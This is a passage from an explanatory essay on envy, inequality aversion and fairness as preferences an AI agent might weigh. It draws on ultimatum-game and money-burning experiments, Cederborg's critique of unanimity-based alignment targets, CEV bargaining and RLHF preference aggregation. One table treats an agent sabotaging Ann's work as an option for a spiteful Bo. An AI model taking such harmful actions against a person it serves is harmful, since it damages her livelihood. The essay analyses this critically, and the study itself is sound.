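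The estimates vary widely around these averages. Of the 145 estimates of alpha, 57 were zero or negative. A negative alpha means people who are behind are pleased when the other person gains even more. In most studies that estimated both parameters, people minded being ahead at least as much as being behind, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. Nunnari and Pozzi also found almost no correlation between alpha and beta, so knowing how Bo reacts to being behind does little to help predict how he would feel if he were ahead.

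The median alpha was 0.30 in games where the other player also made a choice, but −0.07 when one person chose between ways of dividing money. This difference is the most useful result for telling the motives apart. Nunnari and Pozzi take it as support for the idea that alpha also measures how people respond to the way others treat them.

| Estimate of alpha | Value | Bo's utility under Steep |
|---|---|---|
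| Weighted average of all estimates | 0.467 | 3.6 |
| Median where the other player also chooses | 0.30 | 6.6 |
| Median where one person chooses alone | −0.07 | 13.3 |

Bo has a utility of 10 in the status quo, so he would refuse Steep under the first two values and welcome it under the third. An agent that relied on published estimates could reach either conclusion, depending on which experiments it had read.

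The choice between Middle and Level is even more sensitive to the estimates used. With the average alpha for Bo and the average beta for Ann, the sum of their utilities is 27.6 under Steep, 33.6 under Middle and 34 under Level. Correcting for the possibility that journals publish some results more readily than others changes the averages to 0.340 and 0.400, and Middle then beats Level by 34.1 to 34. These estimates come from choices about money, mostly by college students, so they may not hold for points of well-being.

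### Offers that nobody chose

A low offer gives the responder less than the proposer, but it also shows that the proposer chose to keep most of the money. *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) reports an experiment in which some responders received offers from another participant and others received offers that a computer drew at random. Responders accepted unequal offers more often when they came from the computer. The inequality was the same in both cases, so people must refuse low offers partly in response to the person who made them.

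Responders also consider what else the proposer could have offered. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher studied responses to an offer of 2 points out of 10. About 44 percent of responders refused it when the proposer could have offered an equal split, compared with about 18 percent when the proposer had no alternative. Responders in the second case had no reason to blame the proposer, so their refusals are better evidence of envy or of a dislike of gaps. Similarly, Bo might accept Steep if it were the only contract available, but refuse it if he knew that the agent had also found Middle.

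In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In one game, participants chose either $2 for themselves and $8 for another player, or nothing for both. The choice resembled responding to a low offer in an ultimatum game, except that the other player hadn't proposed the split. All 36 participants who made this choice took the unequal split.

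This result is less decisive than it looks, because participants seldom refused even when they had a reason to retaliate. In two other games, the participant faced the same choice after the other player had passed up an equal division, and still only 9 percent refused in one game and 12 percent in the other. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that the comparison is therefore limited evidence about ultimatum games.

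A different choice gives clearer evidence that history matters. Participants could give the other player either 400 or 750 units of money, while their own payment stayed at 400. In Barcelona, two groups of 36 people made this choice. In the first group, the other player had already given up an outcome that would have paid that player 750 and the participant nothing, and only 6 percent of participants denied the other player the extra money. In the second group, the other player had given up an equal split of 550 each, and 33 percent denied it. Participants were much less likely to prevent a gap when the other player had treated them well.

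An agent that estimated Bo's alpha from each of these two situations would get very different numbers, so it would do better to record how each option arose than to store a single number for his envy.

### Letting other people have more

Some people object to falling behind even when nobody has done anything to them. In a Berkeley version of the same choice between 400 and 750, without a first move, 31 percent of 26 participants kept the other player at 400. Raising the payment to 750 would have cost them nothing, so this looks like envy or a dislike of gaps. The 31 percent was the highest rate Charness and Rabin found in a game of this kind. In another game, about half of participants cut their own payment from 400 to 375 to raise the other player's from 400 to 750, although this left them far behind.

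Charness and Rabin conclude that most people care more about increasing the total, and especially about helping whoever has least, than about reducing differences. These motives fitted 97 percent of the choices in games where only one player made a decision, while a dislike of differences fitted 75 percent.

Engelmann and Strobel, in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, tested these motives on economics students in Berlin. In several of their games, a person with a middling payment chose how to divide money between someone richer and someone poorer. The chooser's own payment stayed the same, as in this game with 68 students:

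| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest person | 9.4 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Chooser | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Poorest person | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Total | 18.4 | 18.0 | 17.6 |
| Students who chose it | 27 | 16 | 25 |

The students split almost evenly between choosing the largest total and choosing the best result for the poorest person. When one option offered both, 57 of 68 chose it. In a third type of game, the chooser could narrow the gap with the richer person only by also taking money from the poorer one. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that someone who dislikes being behind would do this, but 70 percent chose the option that was best for both other people. In one variation, 77 percent did so even though it cut their own payment by 22 percent.

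In 2005, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* that the result depended partly on who took part. They found that people outside economics cared much less about the total. They suggested that economics students choose their subject partly because they already care about the total, and also learn in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. The first explanation seems more likely, because Engelmann and Strobel ran their sessions in the first weeks of introductory courses. Either way, an agent shouldn't use economics students' choices as a guide to what translators or their customers want.

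A more basic ambiguity remains despite the reply. Someone who picks Option C may want to reduce the gap, as an egalitarian would, or to help the poorest person whatever the others have, as a defender of the priority view would. To tell these motives apart, researchers have to offer a smaller gap that benefits nobody. In the games where they did, most people turned it down.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

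Some people destroy others' money when they have the chance, even if they have to pay to do it. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 people into groups of four, who first earned money by betting. Two people in each group, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, received more to bet with and later a large gift, which everyone could see. The advantaged players ended up with about £11 on average and the others with about £6.

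All four could then anonymously destroy the others' money, paying between 2 and 25 pence for each pound destroyed. Nobody could gain money from this, yet 62.5 percent of participants destroyed some of the others' money, and the average participant lost 48.7 percent of their earnings. The price made little difference until it reached 25 pence.

Most people destroyed at least as much of the richest player's money as of the next richest player's, which suggests envy. But disadvantaged players were also more inclined to destroy gifts than winnings from bets, although a pound from either source created the same gap. This fits a complaint about undeserved advantages better than simple envy. Advantaged players destroyed money too, and Zizzo and Oswald think they may have been retaliating in advance because they expected others to destroy theirs.

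The setting may have encouraged this behaviour, because participants had spent ten minutes or more practising how to eliminate other people's earnings and then had no other way to affect them. A few may also have misunderstood the rules, although extra explanations didn't reduce the amount destroyed. Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* reports less destruction in a later experiment, where almost half of the participants burned money and eliminated about 23 percent of the others' earnings.

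In another version, the joy-of-destruction game, two players start with $10 each, and either can pay $1 to burn $5 of the other's money. Since they start equal, there is nothing to envy, and burning money would create a gap between them. Neither has mistreated the other. The essay by Edge reports that among herders in southern Namibia, 40 percent of those from poor grazing land burned their partner's money, compared with about 23 percent of those from better land. It links this behaviour to competition for scarce resources. People who burn money in this game would want Ann to do worse even if she were no better off than Bo, and Harsanyi's argument against ill will applies most directly to them.

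### Children, candy and erasers

Experiments with children suggest that the aversion to getting less than someone else develops earlier than the aversion to getting more. In 2011, Peter Blake and Katherine McAuliffe tested pairs of children aged four to eight. An experimenter divided candy between the two, and one child could accept the division or refuse it, in which case neither got any. Children of all ages often refused one piece for themselves and four for their partner. Only the eight-year-olds also tended to refuse four for themselves and one for their partner.

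The younger children's behaviour looks like envy or a wish not to come off worst. It is unlikely to be retaliation, since the partner hadn't chosen the division. The eight-year-olds were giving up their own advantage, which envy can't explain. They may have disliked the gap itself or wanted to look fair. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues later ran the same game in seven countries. Children in all seven came to refuse when they would get less than their partner, but only those in Canada, Uganda and the United States also refused when they would get more, so objecting to one's own advantage seems to depend more on culture than objecting to a disadvantage does.

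In a 2012 paper, Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson described an experiment in which the children making the choice had nothing to gain themselves. They told children aged six to eight about two boys who would get erasers as a reward for cleaning their room. There were five erasers, so each boy could have two, and most children wanted to throw the fifth away rather than give it to either boy. According to FEE, an American free-market think tank, children still divided things equally when they heard that the recipients would never know if one had received more. They therefore weren't just trying to spare the feelings of whoever got less.

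Throwing away the fifth eraser is a small case of levelling down. But when the children heard that one boy had done more of the work, they gave him the extra eraser. In later experiments, they were also more willing to accept an unequal result if an impartial procedure, such as a spinner, had produced it. Favouring one boy without a reason seems to be what bothers them.

### Unfairness or inequality?

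In *Why people prefer unequal societies*, Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom (2017) argue that findings like these have misled researchers. They say that people object to unfairness, and that there is no evidence that inequality itself bothers them. They point out that people who describe an ideal society usually make it unequal. When Michael Norton and Dan Ariely asked Americans about the ideal distribution of wealth, the average answer gave the richest fifth about three times as much as the poorest fifth.

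The argument goes roughly like this:

1. In most laboratory experiments, nobody has done anything to deserve more than anyone else.
2. An equal division is therefore also the fair one, so a preference for equal divisions could be a preference for fairness.
3. When the two come apart, for instance because one person has worked harder, people choose a fair inequality over an unfair equality.
4. So the experiments give no reason to think that people dislike inequality itself.

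The first two steps are convincing. Fehr and Schmidt explain that they treat equality as the fair outcome because participants enter the laboratory as equals and get their roles at random. The findings on erasers and on Zizzo and Oswald's gifts support the third step. Fehr and Charness (2024) also review evidence that merit and luck affect how people want to divide money.

The fourth step goes too far. Someone can care about both fairness and equality, and put fairness first when they conflict. An ideal society in which the richest fifth have three times as much as the poorest fifth is also far more equal than the United States. People may regret that much inequality but accept it because they think it encourages work. Commenters on Crooked Timber's *The poverty of psychology* (2017) also pointed out that equality need not mean equal money. Cohen, for instance, accepted higher pay for arduous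 work.

Bloom argues this more strongly in a separate essay, writing that studies of children and small-scale societies do not show "a smidgen of evidence" that people naturally value equality for its own sake. He does think they show a strong motive not to get less than anyone else. If Bo has this motive, he may refuse Steep even when it is fair, and the agent still has to decide whether to count that motive.

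Some newer research points the other way. AlphaGalileo's *Aversion to Inequality Drives Support for Redistribution* describes a study from the universities of Zurich, Lille and Copenhagen. The study found that support for redistribution depends on how much people dislike inequality as well as on their own finances. That dislike could still include a belief that the rich don't deserve their money.

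*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) compared people's attitudes to risks to their own life satisfaction with their attitudes to inequality in a society. It found that 79 percent were averse to personal risk, 87 percent were averse to inequality, and 73 percent were more averse to inequality than to risk. If people judged a society only by imagining that they could end up as anyone in it, the two aversions should be equally strong. So for most participants, disliking inequality seems to be more than a form of caution. But they may have been giving priority to the worst-off rather than objecting to gaps.

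Parents who divide resources between their own children have no reason to envy either child. *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality* (2026) estimated how 246 parents made such choices. It classed 31 (12.6 percent) as following maximin and 26 (10.6 percent) as maximising the total. The other 189 fell in between, and most of them tolerated moderate inequality. An agent that used either pure rule would match fewer than one in seven of these parents.

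*What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) used a different measure of inequality aversion, also called alpha. It averaged 0.72 among people who gave money to charity and 0.54 among those who didn't. Volunteers also averaged higher than non-volunteers. If envy were the main reason people dislike inequality, we wouldn't expect generous people to dislike it more. But aversion was weakest, at 0.34, among people who rated their life satisfaction at 10 out of 10, while those who rated it at 2 or below averaged 0.67. Some people may dislike inequality partly because they are doing badly themselves.

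### From small stakes to large gains

Most of these experiments involve sums that people can easily afford to lose, so refusing may be a cheap way to express anger. Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that the smallest acceptable share is the same for any sum. With an alpha of 0.5, a responder would turn down 50,000 dollars if the proposer kept 950,000, which is hard to believe.

Experiments in poorer countries can use larger stakes. In Indonesia, Lisa Cameron ran ultimatum games over 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income for her participants. Of 37 proposers, 57 percent offered between 40 and 50 percent of the money, compared with 66 percent when the stakes were a fifth as large. In Slovakia, raising the stakes 25-fold increased the share of offers below a quarter of the money from 0.4 to 8 percent. With larger stakes, proposers were slightly more willing to make low offers, but most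 still made decent ones.

But offers don't show what responders would have tolerated. If nearly everyone offers 40 percent or more, researchers rarely see how people respond to a small share of a large sum. To observe such responses, Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran an experiment in India with much larger stakes and a design that prompted many low offers. They reported in 2011 that as the stakes rose, responders refused the same percentage less often, and the refusal rate approached zero.

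If this holds more widely, Bo might refuse 2 dollars out of 22 and still accept a contract that gave him the same share of a large increase in income. An agent that learned his alpha from small sums would then turn down gains he badly wanted. The agent could also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much he minds inequality, because laboratory players are usually strangers who never see each other again, while Bo would work beside Ann for years. Card and colleagues found unhappiness among university staff who learned what their coworkers earned, which suggests that people can mind a pay gap even when they have no wish to refuse their salaries. If Bo accepted Steep, that would show he prefers it to the status quo, but he might still mind the gap.

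Results from one country also may not hold in another. In *Homo Æqualis*, Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009) found that behaviour in three bargaining games varied markedly across 15 societies. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* reports that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly refused offers of more than half. Fehr and Schmidt's model rules this out for anyone with a beta below 1. These responders may have disliked being ahead or wanted to avoid the social debt that comes with a large gift, and neither motive is envy.

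### What an agent could learn from a refusal

Blount's computer drew its offers at random, so nobody could blame it for favouring one side. But an AI agent that proposes Steep to Ann and Bo has searched for contracts, compared them and picked one, and Bo may suspect that its designers or Ann influenced the choice. If he sees it as neutral, he may accept terms from it that he would refuse from Ann. The agent shouldn't take his acceptance as a sign that the terms are fair, since people who are reluctant to get angry at a computer could accept a bad deal from it.

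The agent could learn more by varying the question. It could ask Bo whether he would accept (30, 12) if a lottery had produced it, and whether he would cut Ann's score from 30 to 20 if his own stayed at 12. Someone who accepts the lottery result and leaves Ann's score alone, but refuses Steep when the agent proposes it, probably objects to how the agent made its choice. Someone who would cut her score whether the lottery or the agent produced it is envious or dislikes gaps. To distinguish envy from a dislike of gaps, the agent could offer Bo the 30 instead, or ask him to choose for two strangers. If he happily takes the 30 and has no view about what the strangers should get, envy is the likelier explanation.

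The answers would still be imperfect evidence. They are hypothetical, and if Bo knows that the agent discounts envy and respects concerns for fairness, he has a reason to present his envy as a concern for fairness. Small real payments would give him a reason to answer honestly, but would bring back the problem of low stakes. The wording could also influence his answers. In money-burning experiments, people have changed which players they target when researchers described the same choices as creating money instead of destroying it.

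The agent should therefore keep several explanations in mind and focus on those that would change its decision. If Bo would refuse Steep only because Middle was available, the agent can explain why it prefers Steep or choose Middle. If he objects to the broken promise about his training course, it can arrange the course. The agent only has to decide how much weight to give a wish not to be behind if Bo would refuse in every version, and the experiments can't determine that weight.

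## Whether an AI serving many people can benefit all of them

However envious Bo is, the agent can always offer him Level, which gives both partners 7 more points and creates no gap between them. The views discussed so far assume that a group has at least one option like this. Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that a powerful AI serving billions of people would have none, because anything it did, including doing nothing, would make things worse in somebody's eyes.

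Cederborg was criticising an idea from the AI researcher known as davidad. In the 2023 post *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad argued that any plan for powerful AI should try to leave every citizen better off than in a world without superintelligence, and to do so fairly, whether judged by people's own opinions or by their well-being.

### A fanatic and a heretic

Suppose Gregg believes that heretics deserve punishment and that any sufficiently powerful AI has a duty to punish them. Dave is a heretic by Gregg's standards and doesn't want to suffer. Cederborg's argument then goes roughly like this:

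1. An option benefits everyone only if nobody prefers the baseline, a world without a powerful AI.
2. A powerful AI will either punish Dave or leave him alone.
3. If it punishes him, Dave prefers the baseline.
4. If it leaves him alone, Gregg prefers the baseline, because he thinks an unethical AI in charge of the world is worse than no AI, whatever else he might get.
5. So no option benefits everyone.

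Gregg prefers a world without the AI, even though nobody is punishing Dave now, because he objects to the AI neglecting its duty. Similarly, many people would condemn a trained firefighter who ignored a burning house, but not a town that had no fire brigade.

Cederborg's argument requires only one person like Gregg. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of holding such a view, the chance that a population of eight billion included nobody like him would be about 1 in 3,000. An office of two translators would almost certainly include nobody like him.

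Such conflicts can also arise between people who wish no one harm. In another of Cederborg's cases, ancient Egyptian builders took the stones of an old temple to make a newer one, which later fell down too. Intef thinks a powerful AI must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and Ahmose thinks it must rebuild the newer one. If both would rather have no AI than one that fails in this duty, no option satisfies them both.

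The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. The first premise counts what people want for the whole world as well as for themselves. Economists can define a Pareto improvement this way, but they don't have to. *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* (2017) does so by letting each person judge the entire allocation of goods. The fourth premise requires a preference that no benefit could outweigh, and most hostility isn't that strong.

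### Nine heretics and twenty cakes

A commenter on Cederborg's post replied that fanatics and heretics already trade, which suggests they can find deals that suit both. In the commenter's example, nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each, and an AI can make twenty more. Each heretic wants cake and no torture. The fanatic's score is the number of new cakes he gets, minus the number the heretics get, plus any torture they suffer.

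If everyone gets two new cakes, the fanatic's score falls by 16. If he instead gets eleven and each heretic gets one, his score rises by 2 and each of theirs rises by 1, so the AI has found a Pareto improvement in preferences.

The method works for stronger hostility too. If the heretics share H cakes, and each of these bothers the fanatic s times as much as a cake of his own pleases him, he is no worse off as long as:

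20 − H − sH ≥ 0

H ≤ 20/(1 + s)

The heretics can share up to 10 cakes when s is 1 and up to 4 when s is 4. If the AI can cut the cakes into slices, it can always give the heretics some, unless the fanatic's hostility is infinite.

This split heavily favors the fanatic, though. He is a tenth of the group and gets 55 percent of the cake because he wants the others to have none. Requiring that everyone gain doesn't even rule out torture. Suppose he gains 3 points from each unit of torture inflicted on a heretic, who loses 1 point. The AI could then give everyone two cakes and each heretic one unit of torture. Each heretic would still gain 1 point, and the fanatic would gain 11 (2 from his own cakes, minus 18 for the heretics' cakes, plus 27 from the torture). By their own preferences, this is better for the fanatic than the eleven cakes and no worse for the heretics.

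Finite hostility can also rule out every improvement if it is mutual. Suppose each of n people loses s points for every cake that anyone else gets. Each new cake then adds 1 point to the group's total and removes s(n − 1), so if s is above 1/(n − 1), somebody must end up worse off. In a group of two, s has to be above 1. In a group of ten it only has to be above 1/9, and in a group of a million, about one millionth is enough. (This assumes that people's ill will towards each stranger adds up, which may not be realistic.)

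In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (2009), Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues construct an economy in which people's feelings about each other make it impossible to use all the resources efficiently. To exclude such cases, they assume that people can always share extra resources in a way that makes everyone better off. Cederborg thinks this assumption fails for a powerful AI.

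Every improvement is ruled out only if people mind others' gains even when they gain just as much themselves. Envy alone isn't enough, because an envious person minds having less than others, and equal gains don't change how much less they have.

### Can trade, reflection or a smaller AI get round the problem?

People's willingness to trade is weaker evidence than it seems that they accept gains to others. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that in a competitive market, people who care how others fare often buy and sell exactly as selfish people would. This holds when their ranking of their own possible purchases doesn't depend on what others have. A fanatic may buy bread from a heretic baker because going without would hurt him and barely affect the baker, but he might still object to an AI that could transform the life of every heretic on Earth.

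The commenter also cited surveys in which over 20 percent of people would take a punch so that someone they disliked would get two. That suggests spite is common. But their spite has a limit, since they presumably wouldn't take ten punches for the same result, so we can't tell from the figure how many people are like Gregg.

Cederborg answered that Gregg isn't weighing pros and cons. In Gregg's view, leaving heretics unpunished makes an AI unethical, just as killing someone makes a person a murderer, and nothing it does afterwards changes this. Cederborg thinks such moral reactions are ordinary, even if few people would give up everything else to uphold them.

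If Gregg knew more and reflected longer, he might stop believing that heretics deserve punishment. The commenter gave about a 20 percent chance that such views wouldn't survive reflection. But unanimity requires reflection to change everyone like Gregg. New facts can correct a mistaken belief about heretics, but it is less clear why they would remove a basic value. Developers could design the reflection process so that it always removed such values, but they would then be replacing Gregg's values with the ones they want him to have.

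The most promising reply is that an AI could take smaller actions. The commenter suggested that a powerful AI could create a successor that was unable to punish Dave, or many human-level AIs, none of which would determine the fate of the world. Cederborg responded that creating them would itself determine the fate of the world. That is a good answer for an AI that already has that much power, but it doesn't apply to one that never gets it. Davidad's plan begins with limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, and a timer that shuts the system down. Gregg could accept such a system without thinking it had a duty to punish anyone.

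Someone who wants heretics to go thirsty would object to the waterworks. Cederborg points out that economists ignore people who want heretics to burn in hell when they call a policy a Pareto improvement. This rarely matters in a debate about economic policy, because such people can't block anything. But if an AI could act only with everyone's approval, each of them would have a veto.

### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

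A fanatic who is willing to make a deal may demand a great deal in return. Cederborg found an extreme case in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what to do with a superintelligent AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the AI would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. It would act only where most of these idealised people agreed. For example, it might save everyone from extinction but let them choose their own pizza toppings.

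In one version, each person has a delegate in a simulated parliament. The delegates must bargain over what the AI should do as if it will follow one vote drawn at random, although the AI won't decide that way. This helps minorities because, in an ordinary vote, a solid majority of 51 percent could have the AI torment the other 49 percent even if it only mildly preferred this. If the majority has to bargain as if it had a 49 percent chance of losing, it has a good reason to compromise.

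The pretence also rewards people who want to do harm. In an earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who want the AI to hurt everyone else as much as possible. The other delegates must act as if the fanatics might get their way, so they agree to a lesser punishment in exchange for the fanatics' votes. That punishment can still be horrific if the AI could think of something far worse. The fanatics are sincere, unlike someone who exaggerates his envy to get more compensation.

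Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and added a note with a simple example. Suppose 1 percent of people are trolls who would create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If everyone else would choose Heaven, the random draw is worth this much to an ordinary person:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

That is slightly worse than nothing, so ordinary people would let the trolls have the entire future in return for being left alone. If Hell were only 50 times as bad, the draw would be worth 0.49, and the trolls could demand about half of the future.

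Bo could gain in the same way if he were spiteful. Suppose his utility is his own score minus half of Ann's, while Ann cares only about her own score. The agent could also sabotage Ann's work, which would leave her at 0 and Bo at 17.

| Outcome | Ann's score | Bo's score | Bo's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Steep | 30 | 12 | −3 |
| Middle | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Level | 17 | 17 | 8.5 |
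| Sabotage | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Even chance of Steep or Level | 23.5 | 14.5 | 2.75 |
| Even chance of Steep or Sabotage | 15 | 14.5 | 7 |

If sabotage is impossible, Ann would choose Steep if her vote won, and Bo would choose Level if his did. Both prefer Middle to that gamble, so they can agree on it. If sabotage is possible, Bo would choose it instead, and Level is the only option they both prefer to the new gamble. Because Bo would be willing to ruin her, Ann gets 7 points less than she would under Middle.

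Davidad's proposal would exclude sabotage by letting the winner choose only among Pareto improvements. But if the agent judges improvements by preferences, Bo still gets Level, because out of spite he prefers the status quo to Steep and Middle, which rules them both out. If the agent judges by well-being, all three original options qualify, and the partners again bargain their way to Middle.

An AI that adds up preferences can give one person too much influence even without any bargaining. Cederborg considers a method that rescales each person's preferences to have the same variance before adding them. With a million options, an ordinary person might like half of them equally and dislike the rest, while an obsessive likes exactly one. After rescaling, the difference between a good and a bad option is 2 for the ordinary person and about 1,000 for the obsessive, so the obsessive can outvote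 nearly 500 ordinary people. With 10^20 options, he can outvote about five billion.

### Choosing a baseline

The delegates bargain from the random draw as their baseline, and other baselines would give the fanatic less. In the cake example, suppose the AI hands out all twenty cakes whole and nobody may end up worse off than the baseline by their own judgment. The future without the AI might differ from the present, perhaps because a bakery is about to open that will give each heretic one cake and the fanatic none.

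| Baseline | Fanatic's score at the baseline | Most cakes the heretics can share | Cakes left for the fanatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present, with no new cakes | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The future without the AI | −9 | 14 | 6 |
| An equal split of the new cakes | −16 | 18 | 2 |

The fanatic is equally hostile in each case. He gets less when the baseline already includes cakes for the heretics, because he can't demand compensation from the AI for letting them have what already counts as theirs. But an equal split uses up all the cakes, so if that is the baseline, the AI can only carry out the split and can't improve on it for everyone.

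The baseline also affects Gregg's objection. The commenter suggested comparing each option with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. Gregg could then no longer object to the AI's existence, because it exists in both cases. Cederborg answered that someone else might not think an inactive AI was in charge, and would object only once it acted. The commenter found this second person less convincing, so such people are probably rarer, but even one would have a veto under strict unanimity.

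A terrible baseline doesn't guarantee agreement either. Cederborg imagines one in which the AI makes everyone feel as if they were on fire. Two extreme fanatics have different definitions of heresy, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. If neither will accept relief for a heretic, the AI can't help anyone without one of them objecting. But almost anything, including an ordinary dictatorship, would improve well-being compared with this baseline.

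In a comment on Arbital's article, a reader asks what a newly appointed dictator of the world should do to avoid being unfair. The dictator could divide all resources equally or change nothing, but the reader thinks people could justifiably object to either. Enough growth could ease the conflict. If an AI made the world a hundred times richer, even someone who now has a hundred times the average wouldn't lose from an equal split. But the reader adds that many people also have wishes about how the whole world should be, and these would still compete for resources.

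Choosing a baseline for measuring gains means deciding what people are entitled to before the AI acts. Using the present as the baseline protects whatever people have now, even if they stole it. Using what they would have in the future without the AI accounts for what they would otherwise gain or lose, but it depends on a forecast and could reward someone who was about to seize power. An equal split ignores claims based on work or promises. None of these baselines is neutral, but any baseline that includes harm people would do out of spite is harder to defend, because it rewards them for being willing to do it.

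### What could replace unanimity?

If a plan needed only 99 percent approval, Gregg couldn't block it alone, but the AI could ruin the other 1 percent, about 80 million people in a population of eight billion. Yudkowsky's fallback plan is more selective, since it excludes only people whose idealised selves would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had unchecked power. But ruthless people can still be hungry or ill, so it seems better to ignore some of their wishes than to exclude them entirely.

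The AI could therefore require that nobody lose well-being, and leave out malicious wishes, as Harsanyi did. Gregg would then have no veto, but his health and income would count as much as Dave's. Even this requirement is too strict for single decisions that affect billions of people, since a new railway or a cheaper medicine will put somebody out of work.

The AI could instead apply the test to a long run of decisions. Suppose each decision gives a person a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 point and a 10 percent chance of losing 5. After one decision, 800 million people out of eight billion are worse off. After a hundred, about 2 percent of people are worse off overall. After a thousand, we should expect fewer than one person to be. This works only if the losses fall on different people each time. If the same minority loses from every decision, a longer run makes things worse for them, so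 the AI would have to keep track of who has lost and compensate them.

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, starts from a different principle, that society should follow a person's preference when a choice affects only that person's outcome. Mori also assumes that people and society both follow expected utility theory, and that nobody cares how their own luck is correlated with other people's. Society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of how much each person values their own outcome, and what people want for others can influence only the weights.

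In a milder case of Cederborg's, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he no longer does. An AI that followed the group's wishes would change him, but one that followed Mori's principle would leave him alone if the change affected only his own outcome.

Mori's principle can conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose Ann and Bo both crack their knuckles at home. Each gets 1 point of satisfaction from the habit and loses 2 because the other has it. Both would prefer that neither did it, since each would have 0 points instead of −1. But each person's knuckles are their own affair, so Mori's principle favours letting both continue. Amartya Sen described this kind of conflict between liberty and unanimity in 1970. If Ann and Bo want to stop, they can make a deal with each other, and the AI needn't impose one.

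*The Ethical Mirror*, by Eden and Piacquadio, shows that if an AI's ranking of outcomes always respects unanimous preferences, it must closely follow people's ethical views about others. If those views are paternalistic, the ranking must be too. Mori's approach seems safer for a powerful AI, because the more power the AI has, the more people have to fear from other people's plans for them.

Mori's formula sets the ratio between two people's weights at the geometric mean of the ratios that each group member would choose. If Ann counts her own interests nine times as much as Bo's, and Bo counts both equally, the AI would give Ann three times Bo's weight, which rewards her for being selfish. The formula also assumes that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else, so it doesn't cover Gregg.

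Cederborg's own proposal leaves more room for kindness. The AI would count a preference about a person only if the preference showed concern for that person's well-being or that person approved of counting it. It would count Bo's wish for Ann to recover from an illness, but not his wish for her to lose a client. However, it can be hard to tell what a preference is about. Gregg can say that he has no wish concerning Dave and simply objects to unethical AIs. The rule protects Dave only if the AI recognises that Gregg's objection depends on what happens to Dave.

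The dispute over the temple stones would remain, because it isn't about anyone's own life. Arbital suggests that if two people want different juices and you can bring only one, you might flip a coin, which is still a way of helping them. An AI could do the same for Intef and Ahmose. The loser might wish nobody had built the AI, but he would have had the same chance as his rival.

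## What present AI systems do

The developers of today's AI systems rarely write down a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's. Most of them train a language model on people's ratings of its answers. The way the training combines those ratings implies such a rule, though few people would choose it if they saw it written out.

### How training turns many people into one

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward function that gives each answer a single number, with higher numbers for answers raters pick more often. Finally, they train the model to produce answers with high rewards without drifting too far from how it wrote before.

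The fitting step relies on a simple model of choice. It assumes that a person picks answer x over answer y with this probability:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here u is how much an answer is worth to the person, and β is how reliably they pick the answer worth more to them. This describes one person reasonably well, but developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit one reward to them, as if a single person had made them all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang call this imaginary person a "mythical" user in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025).

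Suppose 100 people ask about a common painkiller, and 20 of them have an allergy that makes it dangerous. One answer warns about the allergy. The other leaves out the warning, and the remaining 80 people slightly prefer it because it is a little shorter. Let β be 5.

| | 20 people with the allergy | 80 people without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the answer with the warning | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
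| Value of the shorter answer | 0 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chance of picking the warning | 99.3% | 32.1% | 45.5% |

The warning is worth two-thirds more on average, but it is preferred in only 45.5 percent of the comparisons, so it gets the lower reward. A model that only maximised the reward would always leave it out.

The strength of the 20 people's preference is mostly lost because a choice between two answers barely shows how much is at stake. They already pick the warning almost every time. If the warning mattered ten times as much to them, its share of the choices would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point, and it would still lose. Some information about strength gets through, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. If the other 80 had picked the shorter answer every time, the warning would have won only about 20 percent of the comparisons.

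### How far short of the best average?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by dividing the best average value a model could achieve by the average it does achieve. In the painkiller example, this ratio is 0.20/0.12, or about 1.7. They then ask how large the ratio can get.

Some loss is unavoidable when each rater makes only one comparison. However many raters there are, no method can guarantee a ratio below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). When β is 5, this bound is about 2.5, so the best possible guarantee is about 40 percent of the best average. For the usual method, with no limit on how far the model can drift, the ratio is at most the square of this bound, or about 6.4 when β is 5.

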